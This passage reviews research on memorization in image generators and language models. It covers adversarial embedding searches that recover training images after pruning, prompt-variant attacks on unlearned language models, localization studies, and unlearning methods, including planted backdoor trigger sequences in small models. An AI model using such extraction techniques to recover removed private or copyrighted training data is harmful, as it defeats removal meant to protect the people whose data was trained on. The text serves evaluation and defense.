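Kowalczuk and colleagues prune the model, then start from the embedding of the memorized image's own caption. At each step, the program adds noise to the memorized image, has the pruned network estimate that noise, and changes the embedding y to reduce the error:

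y ← y − η ∇ᵧ ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, y)‖²

Here η sets the size of the step. The error is the same loss that trains a diffusion model, but the weights stay fixed and only the embedding changes. The program draws new noise and a new noise level at each step, so the embedding has to work from any starting noise and at every stage of generation. After 50 steps, the researchers generate ten pictures from the final embedding. They count the training image as still reproducible if at least one picture has an SSCD score above 0.7.

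The table gives the share of verbatim memorized images that each model could still reproduce.

| Model | From the caption | After 50 steps of optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unpruned | 0.98 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with NeMo | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Wanda | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, unpruned | 1.00 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 with NeMo | 0.06 | 1.00 |
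| Stable Diffusion 2.0 with Wanda | 0.00 | 0.53 |

The figures for version 1.4 cover 112 images. Those for version 2.0 cover only 32, which Kowalczuk and colleagues chose because the unpruned model clearly copied them. They also had to make NeMo prune more neurons in version 2.0 before the captions stopped producing copies.

The search doesn't depend on the caption. When it started from random numbers, it recovered 99% of the images from version 1.4 in 50 steps after pruning with NeMo, and 78% after pruning with Wanda.

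This search requires the model's weights and the image itself, so it can check whether an image was removed but is impractical for stealing pictures. Kowalczuk and colleagues also tried an existing attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, configured to search for written prompts instead of arbitrary embeddings. It recovered no images from the pruned models. Pruning may therefore protect a service whose users can only type prompts, but it gives much less protection once the weights are public.

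### Could the embedding carry the image?

The weights don't change during the search, so the information needed to reproduce the image must come from either the weights or the optimized embedding. The embedding is large enough to hold it, since the latent of a whole picture has only 16,384 numbers. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this possibility on 100 photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. After 1,000 steps, the search had found embeddings that reproduced all of them with scores above 0.7. Finding such an embedding is therefore not evidence that the model has memorized an image.

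What distinguishes memorized images is how quickly the search succeeds. This table shows the share reproduced after different numbers of steps, starting from the caption. (The values at 50 steps differ slightly from the main results, which give 0.72 for Wanda and 0.00 for non-memorized images.)

| Steps | Memorized, after NeMo | Memorized, after Wanda | Not memorized, unpruned model |
|---|---|---|---|
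| 1 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

This answers the objection for NeMo. A single step changes each number in the embedding by at most about 0.1, which moves the whole embedding by roughly a tenth of its usual length. That step brought back 73% of the images but left the average score of non-memorized images at 0.17. The pruned model must still have contained nearly everything needed to make the copies.

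The case against Wanda is good but less clear-cut. Fifty steps raised the average score of non-memorized images from 0.17 to 0.48, so by then the embedding carries some information about its target. That information may have pushed some of the images recovered after Wanda over the threshold, but it can hardly explain the difference between 73% and 2%.

Kowalczuk and colleagues report that non-memorized images need about 500 steps to reach a score of 0.7. That figure seems to describe a typical image, since the search had produced at least one copy of a quarter of the non-memorized images in the table by 150 steps. Images that Stable Diffusion had generated from ordinary captions needed up to 200 steps. These images are a demanding control because the model can already make them from some input, but the search still took much longer for them than for memorized images.

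They also tried to rule out false positives by limiting the length of the embedding, which is close to 250 for real captions. Non-memorized images took 2,000 steps with a limit of 280 and 10,000 with a limit of 220. Memorized images still appeared within 50 steps under the stricter limit, even after pruning. Memorized images are therefore much easier to produce, but no length limit excludes non-memorized ones, and the cut-off at 50 steps is a practical choice. Running cyclic denoising on a pruned model would avoid this problem because it doesn't optimize an embedding.

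The results for template copies are harder to interpret. Kowalczuk and colleagues measured these with a method that scores the foreground and background of a picture separately. By the foreground score, captions reproduced 14% of the images in the unpruned model and none after either kind of pruning. Optimized embeddings reproduced 35% after NeMo and 24% after Wanda, more than captions did in the unpruned model, compared with 7% for non-memorized images. The embeddings likely reproduced more because each one is optimized to match a particular training image, including details that vary between versions of the template, so it may supply details that the model never tied to the caption.

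### Pruning more weights

Pruning more neurons still left almost all the images recoverable. Kowalczuk and colleagues applied NeMo five times, each time searching for new embeddings and then pruning the neurons that these embeddings activated. After the fifth round, the embeddings from the previous search no longer reproduced the images, but a new search still recovered 99% of them.

Pruning more weights with Wanda left fewer memorized images recoverable but lowered image quality. With 1% of the weights in the targeted layers removed, the search recovered 73% of the images. With 5% removed it recovered 8%, and with 10% removed it recovered 1%. FID was 14.44 for the unpruned model and rose to 16.86, 25.53 and 37.34 at these three pruning levels. Pictures made from paraphrases of the memorized captions matched their prompts less well, so the pruning had also damaged the model's ability to draw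 the subjects of the memorized images.

This gradual decline could occur because many weights contribute to each copy, or simply because heavy pruning makes the model worse at drawing any detailed picture. Removing 10% of the weights at random would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Is the image stored in one place?

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorization isn't local, meaning that no small set of inputs, activations or weights is responsible for a given memorized image. Their evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

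In one experiment, 100 searches looked for an input embedding that triggers a single memorized image, each starting from different random numbers. All 100 succeeded, and the embeddings they found were at least as far apart as their starting points. The same happened when the searches started from the captions of 100 unrelated images. Blocking one region of the embedding space therefore can't remove an image, because almost any starting point has a trigger nearby. But these results don't show that the image is spread over many weights, since many different inputs could activate the same small set.

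They next compared activations in the layers that NeMo and Wanda prune. Activations from 100 embeddings that all produced the same image differed from one another about as much as those from 100 captions of different memorized images (slightly less in Wanda's layers). For NeMo's value layers, this adds little to the first result. Those layers process only the text embedding, so very different embeddings will normally give very different activations there, whatever image results.

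The comparison also covers only the first denoising step, when the picture is still almost pure noise. Different embeddings could start the process differently and still lead to the same internal state later. Kowalczuk and colleagues cite the theory of Zhang and colleagues, in which each memorized image has a characteristic "spiky" state, and suggest that an embedding need only steer the network towards it. They also examined the other layers of the U-Net. In the layers that process the image directly, activations differed more between different images than between triggers for the same image, and increasingly so in deeper layers. This means that triggers for the same image do have something in common inside the network, though Kowalczuk and colleagues consider the result unsurprising because different pictures should produce different activations.

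The most direct evidence comes from Kowalczuk and colleagues, who ran each pruning method on different embeddings for the same image and compared the weights it selected. They measured agreement as the number of weights in both selections divided by the number in either. For example, two selections of 100 weights that share 75 have an agreement of 75/125, or 0.6. For Wanda, agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 elsewhere, but the high values are partly an artefact, because a layer where NeMo selects nothing counts as perfect agreement.

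The weights selected using different embeddings for one image agreed about as much as those selected using captions of different images. The selected weights are therefore not specific to one image, and deleting them can't remove that image precisely. Their agreement was still above chance, which would be only about 0.005 for two random selections of 1% of the weights.

Chavhan and colleagues had found the same kind of overlap between groups of captions and concluded that memorized images share a compact subspace. The two findings are compatible, because Wanda may repeatedly select weights that matter whenever an input strongly determines any picture. Deleting those weights would weaken many copies at once without deleting any particular image. Chavhan and colleagues tested their pruned model with a caption-based extraction attack, which couldn't reveal triggers elsewhere in the embedding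 space.

Lian and colleagues, who trace memorization to a few attention heads in the early layers, also report results only for written captions. It is hard to predict whether suppressing those heads would also stop an optimized embedding from reproducing the image. It might, because their method selects heads anew for each prompt and could include the ones the embedding relies on, whereas NeMo prunes a fixed set of neurons. But head suppression works during generation and leaves the weights unchanged. Even if it blocked optimized embeddings, the image would remain in the model, and anyone running the model on their own computer could switch the suppression off.

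These experiments are strong evidence that the known pruning methods don't find where an image is stored, but weaker evidence that no small set of weights stores it. The comparison of selected weights covers only certain layers in the first half and middle of the U-Net, and Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that other parts might show signs of locality.

### Fine-tuning the whole network

Kowalczuk and colleagues propose to remove memorized images by adjusting all of the U-Net's weights. They first use a model pruned with NeMo to generate surrogate images from the memorized captions. These resemble the memorized image in content and style but aren't copies. They then repeatedly search for adversarial embeddings in the model they are training, and teach it to produce the surrogates when it receives them:

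loss = ‖ε − ε̂(x̃ₜ, y_adv)‖² + ordinary loss on other images

where x̃ₜ is a surrogate image with noise added and y_adv is the adversarial embedding. An embedding that used to lead to one exact picture now leads to a range of similar ones. In each pass through the memorized images, the program searches for new embeddings, starting alternately from the caption and from random numbers, so the model also learns to resist triggers far from the caption.

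Both parts of the loss are necessary. After five passes with only the ordinary loss, the search still recovered 98% of the memorized images, so further training on other pictures doesn't erase them. With only the surrogate loss, the search recovered none, but image quality worsened, with FID rising to 30.96.

With both, captions reproduced none of the images after five passes, and 50 steps of optimization recovered 2%. FID improved from 14.44 to 13.61. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the search recovered 6%. Removing all 112 images from version 1.4 took about two and a half hours on a single A100 graphics processor.

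The result also helps test whether the embedding itself contains the image. The targets were the same pictures as before, yet 50 steps of optimization now almost always failed, so these pictures can't simply be easy to encode in an embedding. However, the training was designed to make this kind of search fail, and it can do that without removing all the information about the image from the model.

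A longer search suggests that some trace of the memorized images remained. A 100-step search starting from random numbers recovered 29% of them from the fine-tuned model, compared with 8% of non-memorized images in a 100-step search starting from their captions. When Kowalczuk and colleagues also used 100-step searches during training, the recovery rate fell from 29% to 5%. The method therefore works much better than pruning, but how completely it removes an image depends on how thoroughly the developer searches for triggers during training.

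The improvement in FID also doesn't prove that the model kept its quality. FID was 15.66 after one pass and 15.16 after ten, so the low value after five may be due to chance. Kowalczuk and colleagues also ranked images from five versions of the model with PickScore, a program that predicts which pictures people will prefer. The original had an average rank of 2.61 (lower is better), compared with 3.19 for the fine-tuned model, 2.97 for the NeMo model and 3.49 for the Wanda model. An extra round of training on ordinary images improved the fine-tuned model's rank to 2.74, and only 3% of the memorized images could be reproduced afterwards.

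Kowalczuk and colleagues also tried LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute and restricts how each weight matrix can change, but it failed to remove the images even after 50 passes. They take this as further evidence that memorization is distributed. But they applied LoRA to all fully connected layers, and in one version to the convolutional layers too, so the experiment limited the kind of change in each layer, not the number of layers changed. The result is evidence that small, simple adjustments aren't enough to remove an image, but it doesn't show where the image is stored.

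### Erasing a concept or removing one image

Several older methods also fine-tune an image generator to make it forget something. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared their own method with three of these on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Designed to remove | Reproducible from the caption | After 50 steps of optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | Individual images | – | 0.39 |
| ESD | Concepts | 0.11 | 0.98 |
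| Concept Ablation | Concepts | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Individual memorized images | 0.00 | 0.02 |

SISS, which Alberti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the closest competitor. It trains the model to denoise the images it should keep while making it worse at denoising the one it should forget. SISS balances these two aims because pursuing only the second tends to damage everything else. Each removal started from a fresh copy of the model, which is easier than removing 112 images from the same copy.

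SISS needs a prompt that sometimes produces the copy and sometimes a new picture, so that it has examples of what to forget and what to keep. Kowalczuk and colleagues couldn't find such a prompt for nine of the 112 images and treated those images as still in the model. If the 0.39 figure includes them, SISS failed on about a third of the images it could be applied to. The comparison also favours adversarial fine-tuning, the only method trained against the search used to test it.

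ESD and Concept Ablation were designed for content moderation, such as stopping a model from drawing nudity. ESD trains the model to steer away from whatever a prompt describes, and Concept Ablation trains it to treat the prompt like a related but harmless one. Both aim to change a whole category of pictures, whereas removing a memorized image should leave the model able to draw the same subject.

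Erasing Ann Graham Lotz's name as a concept, for example, would stop the model from drawing her on request, but other embeddings might still produce the memorized portrait. Kowalczuk and colleagues suspect that this is why both methods failed, because each method trains on a single prompt or variations of it. Training longer didn't help. The researchers ran ESD for ten times as many steps as its developers had, and Concept Ablation for 15 times as many, until the results stopped improving. For seven captions, they couldn't find a paraphrase for Concept Ablation that didn't also trigger the memorized image.

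ESD also shows that neither testing with captions nor measuring image quality can establish that an image is gone. It reduced copying in response to captions to 11%, and its FID of 13.45 was slightly better than that of adversarial fine-tuning, but almost every image could still be recovered.

### Old models and newer tests

These results rest mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. Kowalczuk and colleagues chose it because it was the only model with a large public set of prompts known to trigger memorized images. Such sets are less useful for later models. *You Don't Need All That Attention* reports that many prompts listed as memorized for Stable Diffusion 2.0 produce images with low SSCD scores. Including these prompts in a test makes any method of preventing copies look better than it is, because the model copies little on them even without the method. The 32 images that Kowalczuk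 and colleagues kept for version 2.0 avoid this problem, but they are a small sample.

Newer work has tested removing concepts, rather than individual images, from more recent generators. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) tested removal methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, which both use transformers instead of a U-Net, with two attacks that optimize prompts to bring back an erased concept. The attacks' success rate varied greatly between removal methods. BLOCK, the paper's own method, was the most resistant. It intervenes in a layer that all text information has to pass through. According to the paper, these tests don't guarantee robustness. They also don't show whether BLOCK removes the concept or only makes it harder to reach through text.

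Changes to the text embedding raise the same question. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) attributes part of the copying in early versions of Stable Diffusion to the padding after a prompt, which repeats nearly the same summary of the prompt many times and so amplifies the prompt's influence. According to the paper, Stable Diffusion 2.1 copies far fewer images because it avoids this repetition. That would make captions weaker triggers, but only a search using inputs other than captions can show whether the images are still in the weights.

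## Which parts of a language model are needed to recite a training passage?

Disabling part of an image generator can stop a caption from producing a copy of a training image, even though the image remains in the weights. The same problem arises in experiments on language models, most of which use GPT-Neo (2021) and Pythia (2023). Both were trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text and code, so researchers can check whether a passage was in the training data.

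A part of a model can trigger a recitation, be necessary for it, or store some of its text. An internal state triggers the recitation if copying that state into another model is enough to make that model produce the passage too. A component is necessary if the recitation fails without it. A weight stores some of the text if training on the passage changed it in a way that encodes the wording. Necessity is the easiest of these to test, but it is weak evidence of storage. For example, disabling the model's output layer would stop every recitation, but this wouldn't show that the output layer holds all the memorized text.

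### Rare words and an early attention head

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million parameters in 12 layers. From 13,450 passages of 100 tokens, they picked out 442 that the model had memorized, meaning that, given the first 50 tokens, it reproduced the other 50 exactly under greedy decoding. For comparison, they used 12,422 passages where it got no more than the first ten tokens of the continuation right.

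Researchers looked for tokens that trigger recitation by replacing the tokens of each prefix with random ones, one at a time. A single replacement could disrupt the recitation. In a newsletter notice, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix, shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens. On average, though, such replacements disrupted memorized passages less than other passages.

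To find the weights involved, researchers calculated gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would change the loss on a passage. Gradients were smaller overall for memorized passages, since the model already predicts those well, but a larger share of the gradient was in the lower layers, nearest the input. A large gradient means that changing the weight would affect the recitation, but the weight doesn't necessarily store the text.

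They then tried to make the model forget by minimizing

−loss(memorized passage) + KL(changed model, original model)

The first term makes the memorized passage less probable. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's predictions for other passages have changed. Stoehr and colleagues found that ten training steps on only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients removed more memorized text, and disturbed other passages less, than ten steps on all the weights. Adjusting a random 0.1% of the weights didn't work.

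Attention head 2 in layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at zero) stood out in several of these analyses. It attends mainly to the rarest words in the prefix, such as "Washington" or "Subscribe". The correlation between its attention to a token and how common that token is was −0.97. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words as a signature for looking it up. If so, the head would help trigger the recitation, and the text itself could be stored elsewhere. When they copied activations between intact and altered prefixes, they identified other components.

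### Do localization methods find the right weights?

Nobody knows in advance where a model has stored a real training passage, so it's hard to tell whether a localization method has found the right place. Chang, Thomason and Jia addressed this in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2024) with two benchmarks. In the first, INJ, the experimenters write a text into weights they choose, and a method succeeds if it finds those weights. In the second, DEL, they take a text that the model memorized in ordinary training, delete the neurons that a method has located, and check what the model can still recite.

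According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods could find neurons that contributed to a memorized text, but deleting those neurons often affected other memorized texts. Success on INJ is easier to interpret because the experimenters confined the injected text to a few weights, but it may not generalize to ordinary training, which can change all the weights.

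Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether such interventions remove a text or only disable one prompt. They used Chang and colleagues' pruning method to delete 0.1% of the neurons in GPT-Neo 125M. Given the original 50-token prompt, the pruned model reproduced an average of 4 of the next 50 tokens. They then tried about 1,000 variants of each prompt. The best variant recovered 14 tokens on average when they changed the prompt's length, and 11 when they replaced a word with a similar one. With Stoehr and colleagues' sparse fine-tuning, the model reproduced 23 tokens from the original prompt, 36 from the best length change, and 34 from the best word replacement.

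Some of this increase is unsurprising, because the longer prompts included up to 20 tokens of the continuation and the best of many attempts usually beats a single one. But a prompt with one word replaced contains no more of the passage than the original prompt, so the rise from 23 to 34 tokens is good evidence that fine-tuning had left much of the text in the model. Pruning suppressed the text more reliably, but it often made the model write repetitive text, so general damage to the model may explain part of its success.

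### Teaching a model new passages

In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues compared two models that continued training from the same Pythia checkpoint on the same data, except that one also saw new passages at regular intervals. The other model, the control, had never seen these passages because they came from web pages published after the Pile's cutoff date. Comparing the two shows how memorizing a passage changes a model.

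After seeing a passage once, the model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of it on average, even with training batches an eighth the size of Pythia's original ones, which gave the passage more influence. With repeated exposure, later checkpoints memorized longer stretches than earlier ones, so better language models were also better at memorizing.

Most of the models also recited longer stretches of ordinary passages than of the same tokens in random order. Morris and colleagues found that passages with rare words are memorized most, but they measured memorization by how much a model's predictions improved. By that measure, the shuffled passages also did well here, since their perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts them) fell faster. Their perplexity was much higher to begin with, so a model could learn more about them and still recite less.

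To examine how recitation depends on the prompt, Huang and colleagues next replaced the model's internal state at one position and layer of the prompt with the state from an unrelated text, then checked whether the model still predicted the memorized token. Fewer tokens depended on the prompt as the recitation progressed. Many tokens depended instead on nearby grammar, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one. The researchers conclude that no single state in the prompt encodes the whole passage, and that a model may memorize only some of the tokens and predict the rest as it would in ordinary text.

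The experiment supports the claim about the prompt better than the claim about gaps. Once the model starts reciting, the words it has already written can trigger the next ones, so a late token may come from memory without depending on the original prompt. Replacing one state at a time would also miss information that several positions carry.

### Moving states between the two models

Huang and colleagues also used the two models to test which internal states are sufficient for recitation. Using Pythia 160M, they took about 2,000 tokens from memorized passages. The control model already predicted about 25% of these tokens correctly, so general language ability accounts for at least that share. For the remaining tokens, the researchers copied internal states from the model that had memorized the passage into the control model.

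Copying the states at the last layer made the control model produce the right next token in 85% of cases, but copying states at any single layer almost never gave four correct tokens in a row. A copied state can evidently trigger the next token or two, but the control model has to generate later tokens with its own weights, which never encoded the passage.

They then measured how much of the computation the control model's own layers could do. Suppose that copying everything except a layer's new input produces the memorized token in a share p_none of cases. If the control model's layer also receives that input and processes it with its own weights, the share is p_in. If the researchers replace the layer's output with the other model's output, it is p_out. The reuse score is

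R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

If the rates were 10%, 40% and 60%, for example, R would be 0.6. The control model's layer would produce 60% of the effect even though that model had never trained on the passage.

Most attention and MLP layers scored above 0.5, but the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4 scored only about 0.3. Huang and colleagues think these four components probably store memorized information. The low scores are more informative than the high ones, because two models whose training diverged only recently will agree in most of their layers anyway.

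In another experiment, the researchers trained only the MLP layers, which hold 35% of the weights in Pythia 160M, on the new passages and froze the other weights. When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model memorized 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as when they trained all the weights. At one in 50,000, neither this model nor one with only its attention weights trained memorized any of the passages.

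MLP layers can therefore store a passage with the help of attention patterns learned from other text. The experiment doesn't show that passages are stored there when all the weights can change. Huang and colleagues also infer that MLP layers are strictly necessary for memorization, but this is less certain because attention accounts for only 17% of the weights, which left the attention-only model less room to store anything. The failures at one in 50,000 suggest that with fewer repetitions, memorization needs changes in more than one kind of layer.

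### Why bypassing late layers works

These results point to the early layers, but Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal concluded in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (2025) that attention in the late layers is primarily responsible for memorization. They tested six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, using 15,000 memorized passages for each model family. In one layer at a time, they replaced the attention weights with the identity matrix, so that each position kept its own value and received nothing from earlier positions. They left the MLP layers unchanged.

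Bypassing attention in a single layer in the last quarter of the model greatly reduced exact recitation and hardly lowered scores on tests of reasoning and language understanding. Bypassing it in an early layer also ended recitation, but the model stopped writing coherent text. In larger models, bypassing attention in a single late layer had less effect.

Menta and colleagues also bypassed a quarter of the layers at once. Exact recitation fell almost to zero whichever quarter they chose. Late attention is therefore not the only part needed for recitation, but the model's other abilities depend on it less than on the rest.

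Their mathematical analysis suggests that this happens because a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones, which can amplify it, while a change near the end passes through only a few. Even a small disturbance can spoil an exact copy. If it makes the model choose a wrong token one time in 20, a 32-token passage will come out intact only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). A model with that error rate could still do well on multiple-choice questions. The effect of bypassing late layers may therefore reflect how fragile exact copying is rather than where the text is stored.

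All these tests used greedy decoding, so they don't show whether the modified models would still produce the passages if a user sampled many times, as in (n, p)-discoverable extraction.

### Guessed and recalled passages

Another possibility is that early and late layers handle different kinds of memorized text. *Guess or Recall* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) starts from Prashanth and colleagues' classification of memorized passages. A passage is "recite" if it appears more than five times in the training data, "reconstruct" if it follows a repetitive or otherwise predictable template, and "recollect" if neither applies.

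Dentan and colleagues tested whether these categories match differences in attention. For a 64-token passage, each attention head produces a grid of 64 by 64 weights, which a program can treat as an image. They took these grids from Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and trained small image-recognition networks to sort the passages by category. If a category corresponds to a distinct way of using attention, a network should easily learn to recognize it.

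They compared 54 classifications and judged each by its worst category, using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed passages and false assignments. The older classification scored 64.7%. The best one scored 89.0% and has three categories:

| Category | Which passages belong to it |
|---|---|
| Non-memorized | The model doesn't reproduce the next 32 tokens exactly |
| Guess | The model does, and the prefix largely determines the ending, for instance through repetition |
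| Recall | All other memorized passages |

To separate "guess" from "recall", they extended the old "reconstruct" rule with a threshold on ROUGE, a standard measure of overlap between texts. With their correction for chance, the new classification scores 83.6%, and the old one would score about 53% by the same formula, so the improvement isn't explained by three categories being easier to tell apart than four.

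The exact boundary between categories matters little. A three-way classification that kept the old "reconstruct" category and merged the other two kinds of memorized passage scored 87.7%. Separating passages by how often they appear in the training data did not help. Dentan and colleagues conclude that repetition makes memorization more likely but doesn't change the attention mechanism behind it.

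In Pythia 12B, the networks relied on different layers to recognize each category. For guessed passages, the most informative attention was in layer 6 of 36, where it often linked the ending to matching text in the prefix. For recalled passages, it was in the last layer, between tokens close to each other. For non-memorized text, the middle layers were the most informative.

Dentan and colleagues use this to explain the conflicting results. They found that 54% of the memorized passages in Stoehr's sample were snippets of code, whose strict syntax makes the ending easier to guess. That could be why early layers stood out in that sample. Bypassing late layers would disrupt recalled passages but spare most other text, which depends more on the middle layers.

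This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A layer can help a classifier tell two categories apart without being necessary for either, and Dentan and colleagues didn't disable any layers to check. They also left out the MLP layers. The injection experiments fit the explanation poorly. They included passages in random order, whose endings no model could guess, and early layers still had the lowest reuse scores.

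### Measuring where a model learns a passage

A newer study raises another problem for this explanation. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) filtered out code and passages with repeated phrases, which should remove many of the guessable passages, but still found that memorization mainly involved the lower layers.

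They examined Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters at checkpoints throughout training. At each checkpoint they simulated one more training step that included the passage, and calculated how much each part of the resulting weight change lowered the loss on that passage. The effect of an update u on the loss is

effect = −‖g‖ · ‖u‖ · cos(g, u)

where g is the gradient of the loss, averaged over the step. The effect is large if the loss is sensitive to the weights, the update is big, and the two point in similar directions.

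In Pythia 1B, the direction of a passage's gradient matched that of its own update more closely when the model had memorized the passage. The cosine between the two was typically 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages with more than five copies, about 0.25 for rarer memorized ones, and about 0.18 for passages the model hadn't memorized. The lower layers contributed most to this alignment, and the MLP layers contributed about twice as much for memorized passages as for the others.

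In the same calculation, updates from other training data tended to undo the memorization of frequently repeated passages, mostly in layers 0 to 3, but had little effect on rarer memorized passages. Eichin and colleagues suggest that this is why some passages need many repetitions, while others remain memorized after only a few. The forgetting was weaker in larger models. The simulated updates are approximations because Pythia's developers did not release the optimizer's internal state.

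Next, they set the weights with the strongest influence to zero. In Pythia 1B, zeroing about 0.002% of the non-embedding weights stopped the model from reciting the 64 memorized passages in the sample and raised the loss on ordinary text by less than 0.1 per token. Most of these weights were in attention layers, although learning had been concentrated in the MLPs. The weights a model most needs to recite a passage are evidently not always where it learned most about that passage.

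Eichin and colleagues chose the weights by their total influence on all 64 passages, so the result doesn't show that each passage has its own small set of weights. Silencing a single attention head, head 0 in layer 0 of Pythia 1B, had a similarly broad effect and left only six of the passages extractable. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by about 0.25 per token, a noticeable loss of quality. The sample is only a fraction of what Pythia has memorized, so a head that affects nearly all of it is more likely to pass on information that many recitations need than to store the passages themselves. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

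### How local is recitation?

The experiments disagree less once one separates them by the role they test.

| Study | Intervention or measurement | Parts that stood out | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoehr and colleagues | Changing prefix tokens, tuning high-gradient weights | Rare words, lower layers, one early head | Trigger and influence on recitation |
| Huang and colleagues | Copying states between models | A few early MLP and attention layers | Sufficiency for the next token, possible storage |
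| Huang and colleagues | Training only the MLP weights | MLP layers | Ability to store text |
| Menta and colleagues | Bypassing attention | Every quarter of the model, the last with least damage | Necessity |
| Dentan and colleagues | Classifying attention patterns | Early layers for guessed text, late ones for recalled text | Association only |
| Eichin and colleagues | Simulating training steps | Lower layers, MLPs | Where learning takes place |
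| Eichin and colleagues | Zeroing weights | A tiny set, mostly in attention layers | Necessity |

The evidence suggests that language models tend to store memorized passages in the lower layers and the MLPs. Eichin and colleagues found that the influence of a memorized passage was spread across the whole model, with peaks in some regions. Storing a passage is different from being necessary to recite it, since a very small set of weights can be necessary for reciting many passages. No experiment has isolated a set of weights that holds one passage and nothing else.

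Testing with reworded prompts is also less strict than searching over arbitrary text embeddings, as Kowalczuk and colleagues did with pruned image generators. A similar search on language models would need unseen passages as a control, just as the image search needs unseen images.

All of these results come from GPT-Neo and Pythia. Even the 2026 experiments used Pythia, which has public training data, many saved checkpoints and an exhaustive list of memorized passages. The largest model tested has 12 billion parameters, and two of the clearest local effects weakened with size. Bypassing one late layer mattered less in larger models, and the single decisive head disappeared above 1 billion parameters. Memorization may therefore be harder to localize in recent models. Huang and colleagues suggest OLMo, a more recent family with open training data, for testing whether their findings generalize.

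## Can memorized text be removed from a language model by pruning or editing?

Researchers can try to remove a memorized passage without knowing where the model stores it. They search for weights they can delete to stop the model from reproducing the passage without harming its other abilities. Some methods come close to this by the usual measurements. It is less certain that they remove the text, because supposedly removed material has often reappeared when researchers changed the prompt, sampled several outputs or trained the model a little further.

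### What a removal claim has to show

Unlearning ideally produces a model that behaves as if it had been trained without the passage. Retraining a large model after every deletion request would cost too much, so researchers try to get the same behaviour by editing the existing model. They usually report the share of known memorized passages that the edited model still completes exactly under greedy decoding, along with its perplexity on other text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Both figures are necessary because an edit that ruins the model also stops it from reproducing memorized passages.

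Counting only exact matches can overstate how well an edit removes memorized text, because the edited model may change one word of a passage and recite the rest. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), which proposes an edit based on loss curvature, therefore also counts near-verbatim completions.

Greedy decoding can also miss a passage that random sampling would still extract. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of one token in a 32-token passage to 0.3 and leaves the other 31 at 0.95. If some other token is now more probable at that point, greedy decoding never produces the passage, but random sampling still produces it about once in 16 tries.

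An edit may also stop only one prompt from producing the memorized text, as pruning did with captions in image generators, so researchers need to try other prompts. They can fine-tune the edited model briefly, on related text or on part of the removed text, and check whether it produces the rest again. The best control is a model that never saw the removed text, because giving it the same fine-tuning shows how much a model learns from the fine-tuning alone.

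### BalancedSubnet

In *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024), Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues compared 17 ways of preventing or removing memorization. Three changed the training procedure, three fine-tuned the finished model, and eleven deleted neurons or weights. BalancedSubnet, one of five methods they devised, gave the best balance between removing memorized text and preserving the model's performance.

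BalancedSubnet gives every weight a score, which starts out random. In each round, the program sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, runs the model on a mixture of memorized and ordinary sequences, and calculates

loss = w · (loss on ordinary sequences) − (1 − w) · (loss on memorized sequences)

It then adjusts the scores to lower this quantity and repeats the process with the original weights, so only the scores change during the search. Dropping a weight is all or nothing, which gives no useful gradient, so the program calculates the gradient as if the choice were gradual. At the end, it permanently deletes the weights with the highest scores.

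The value of w determines how much the loss on ordinary text may rise in exchange for removing memorized text. Suppose w = 0.7 and deleting a weight raises the loss on memorized sequences by 1. If the loss on ordinary sequences rises by 0.2, the total changes by 0.14 − 0.3, or −0.16, so deleting the weight is worthwhile. If it rises by 0.5, the total goes up by 0.05, and the weight should stay. An earlier version, Subnet, used only the memorized sequences and often deleted weights that the model needed for other text.

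The method therefore needs a list of the passages to remove and a sample of text to preserve. The user must also choose the number of passes, the share of weights to delete and the value of w. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried many combinations and reported the best run for each method.

BalancedSubnet was developed on small models, with 418,000 to 9.6 million parameters, whose training data included planted artificial sequences. Some sequences contained random changes. Others had a "backdoor", a trigger token followed by a single repeated token. In a four-layer model trained on Wikipedia, BalancedSubnet removed all the memorized backdoors, while every other deletion method left more than 93% of them. It also raised the model's perplexity from 63.2 to 71.9.

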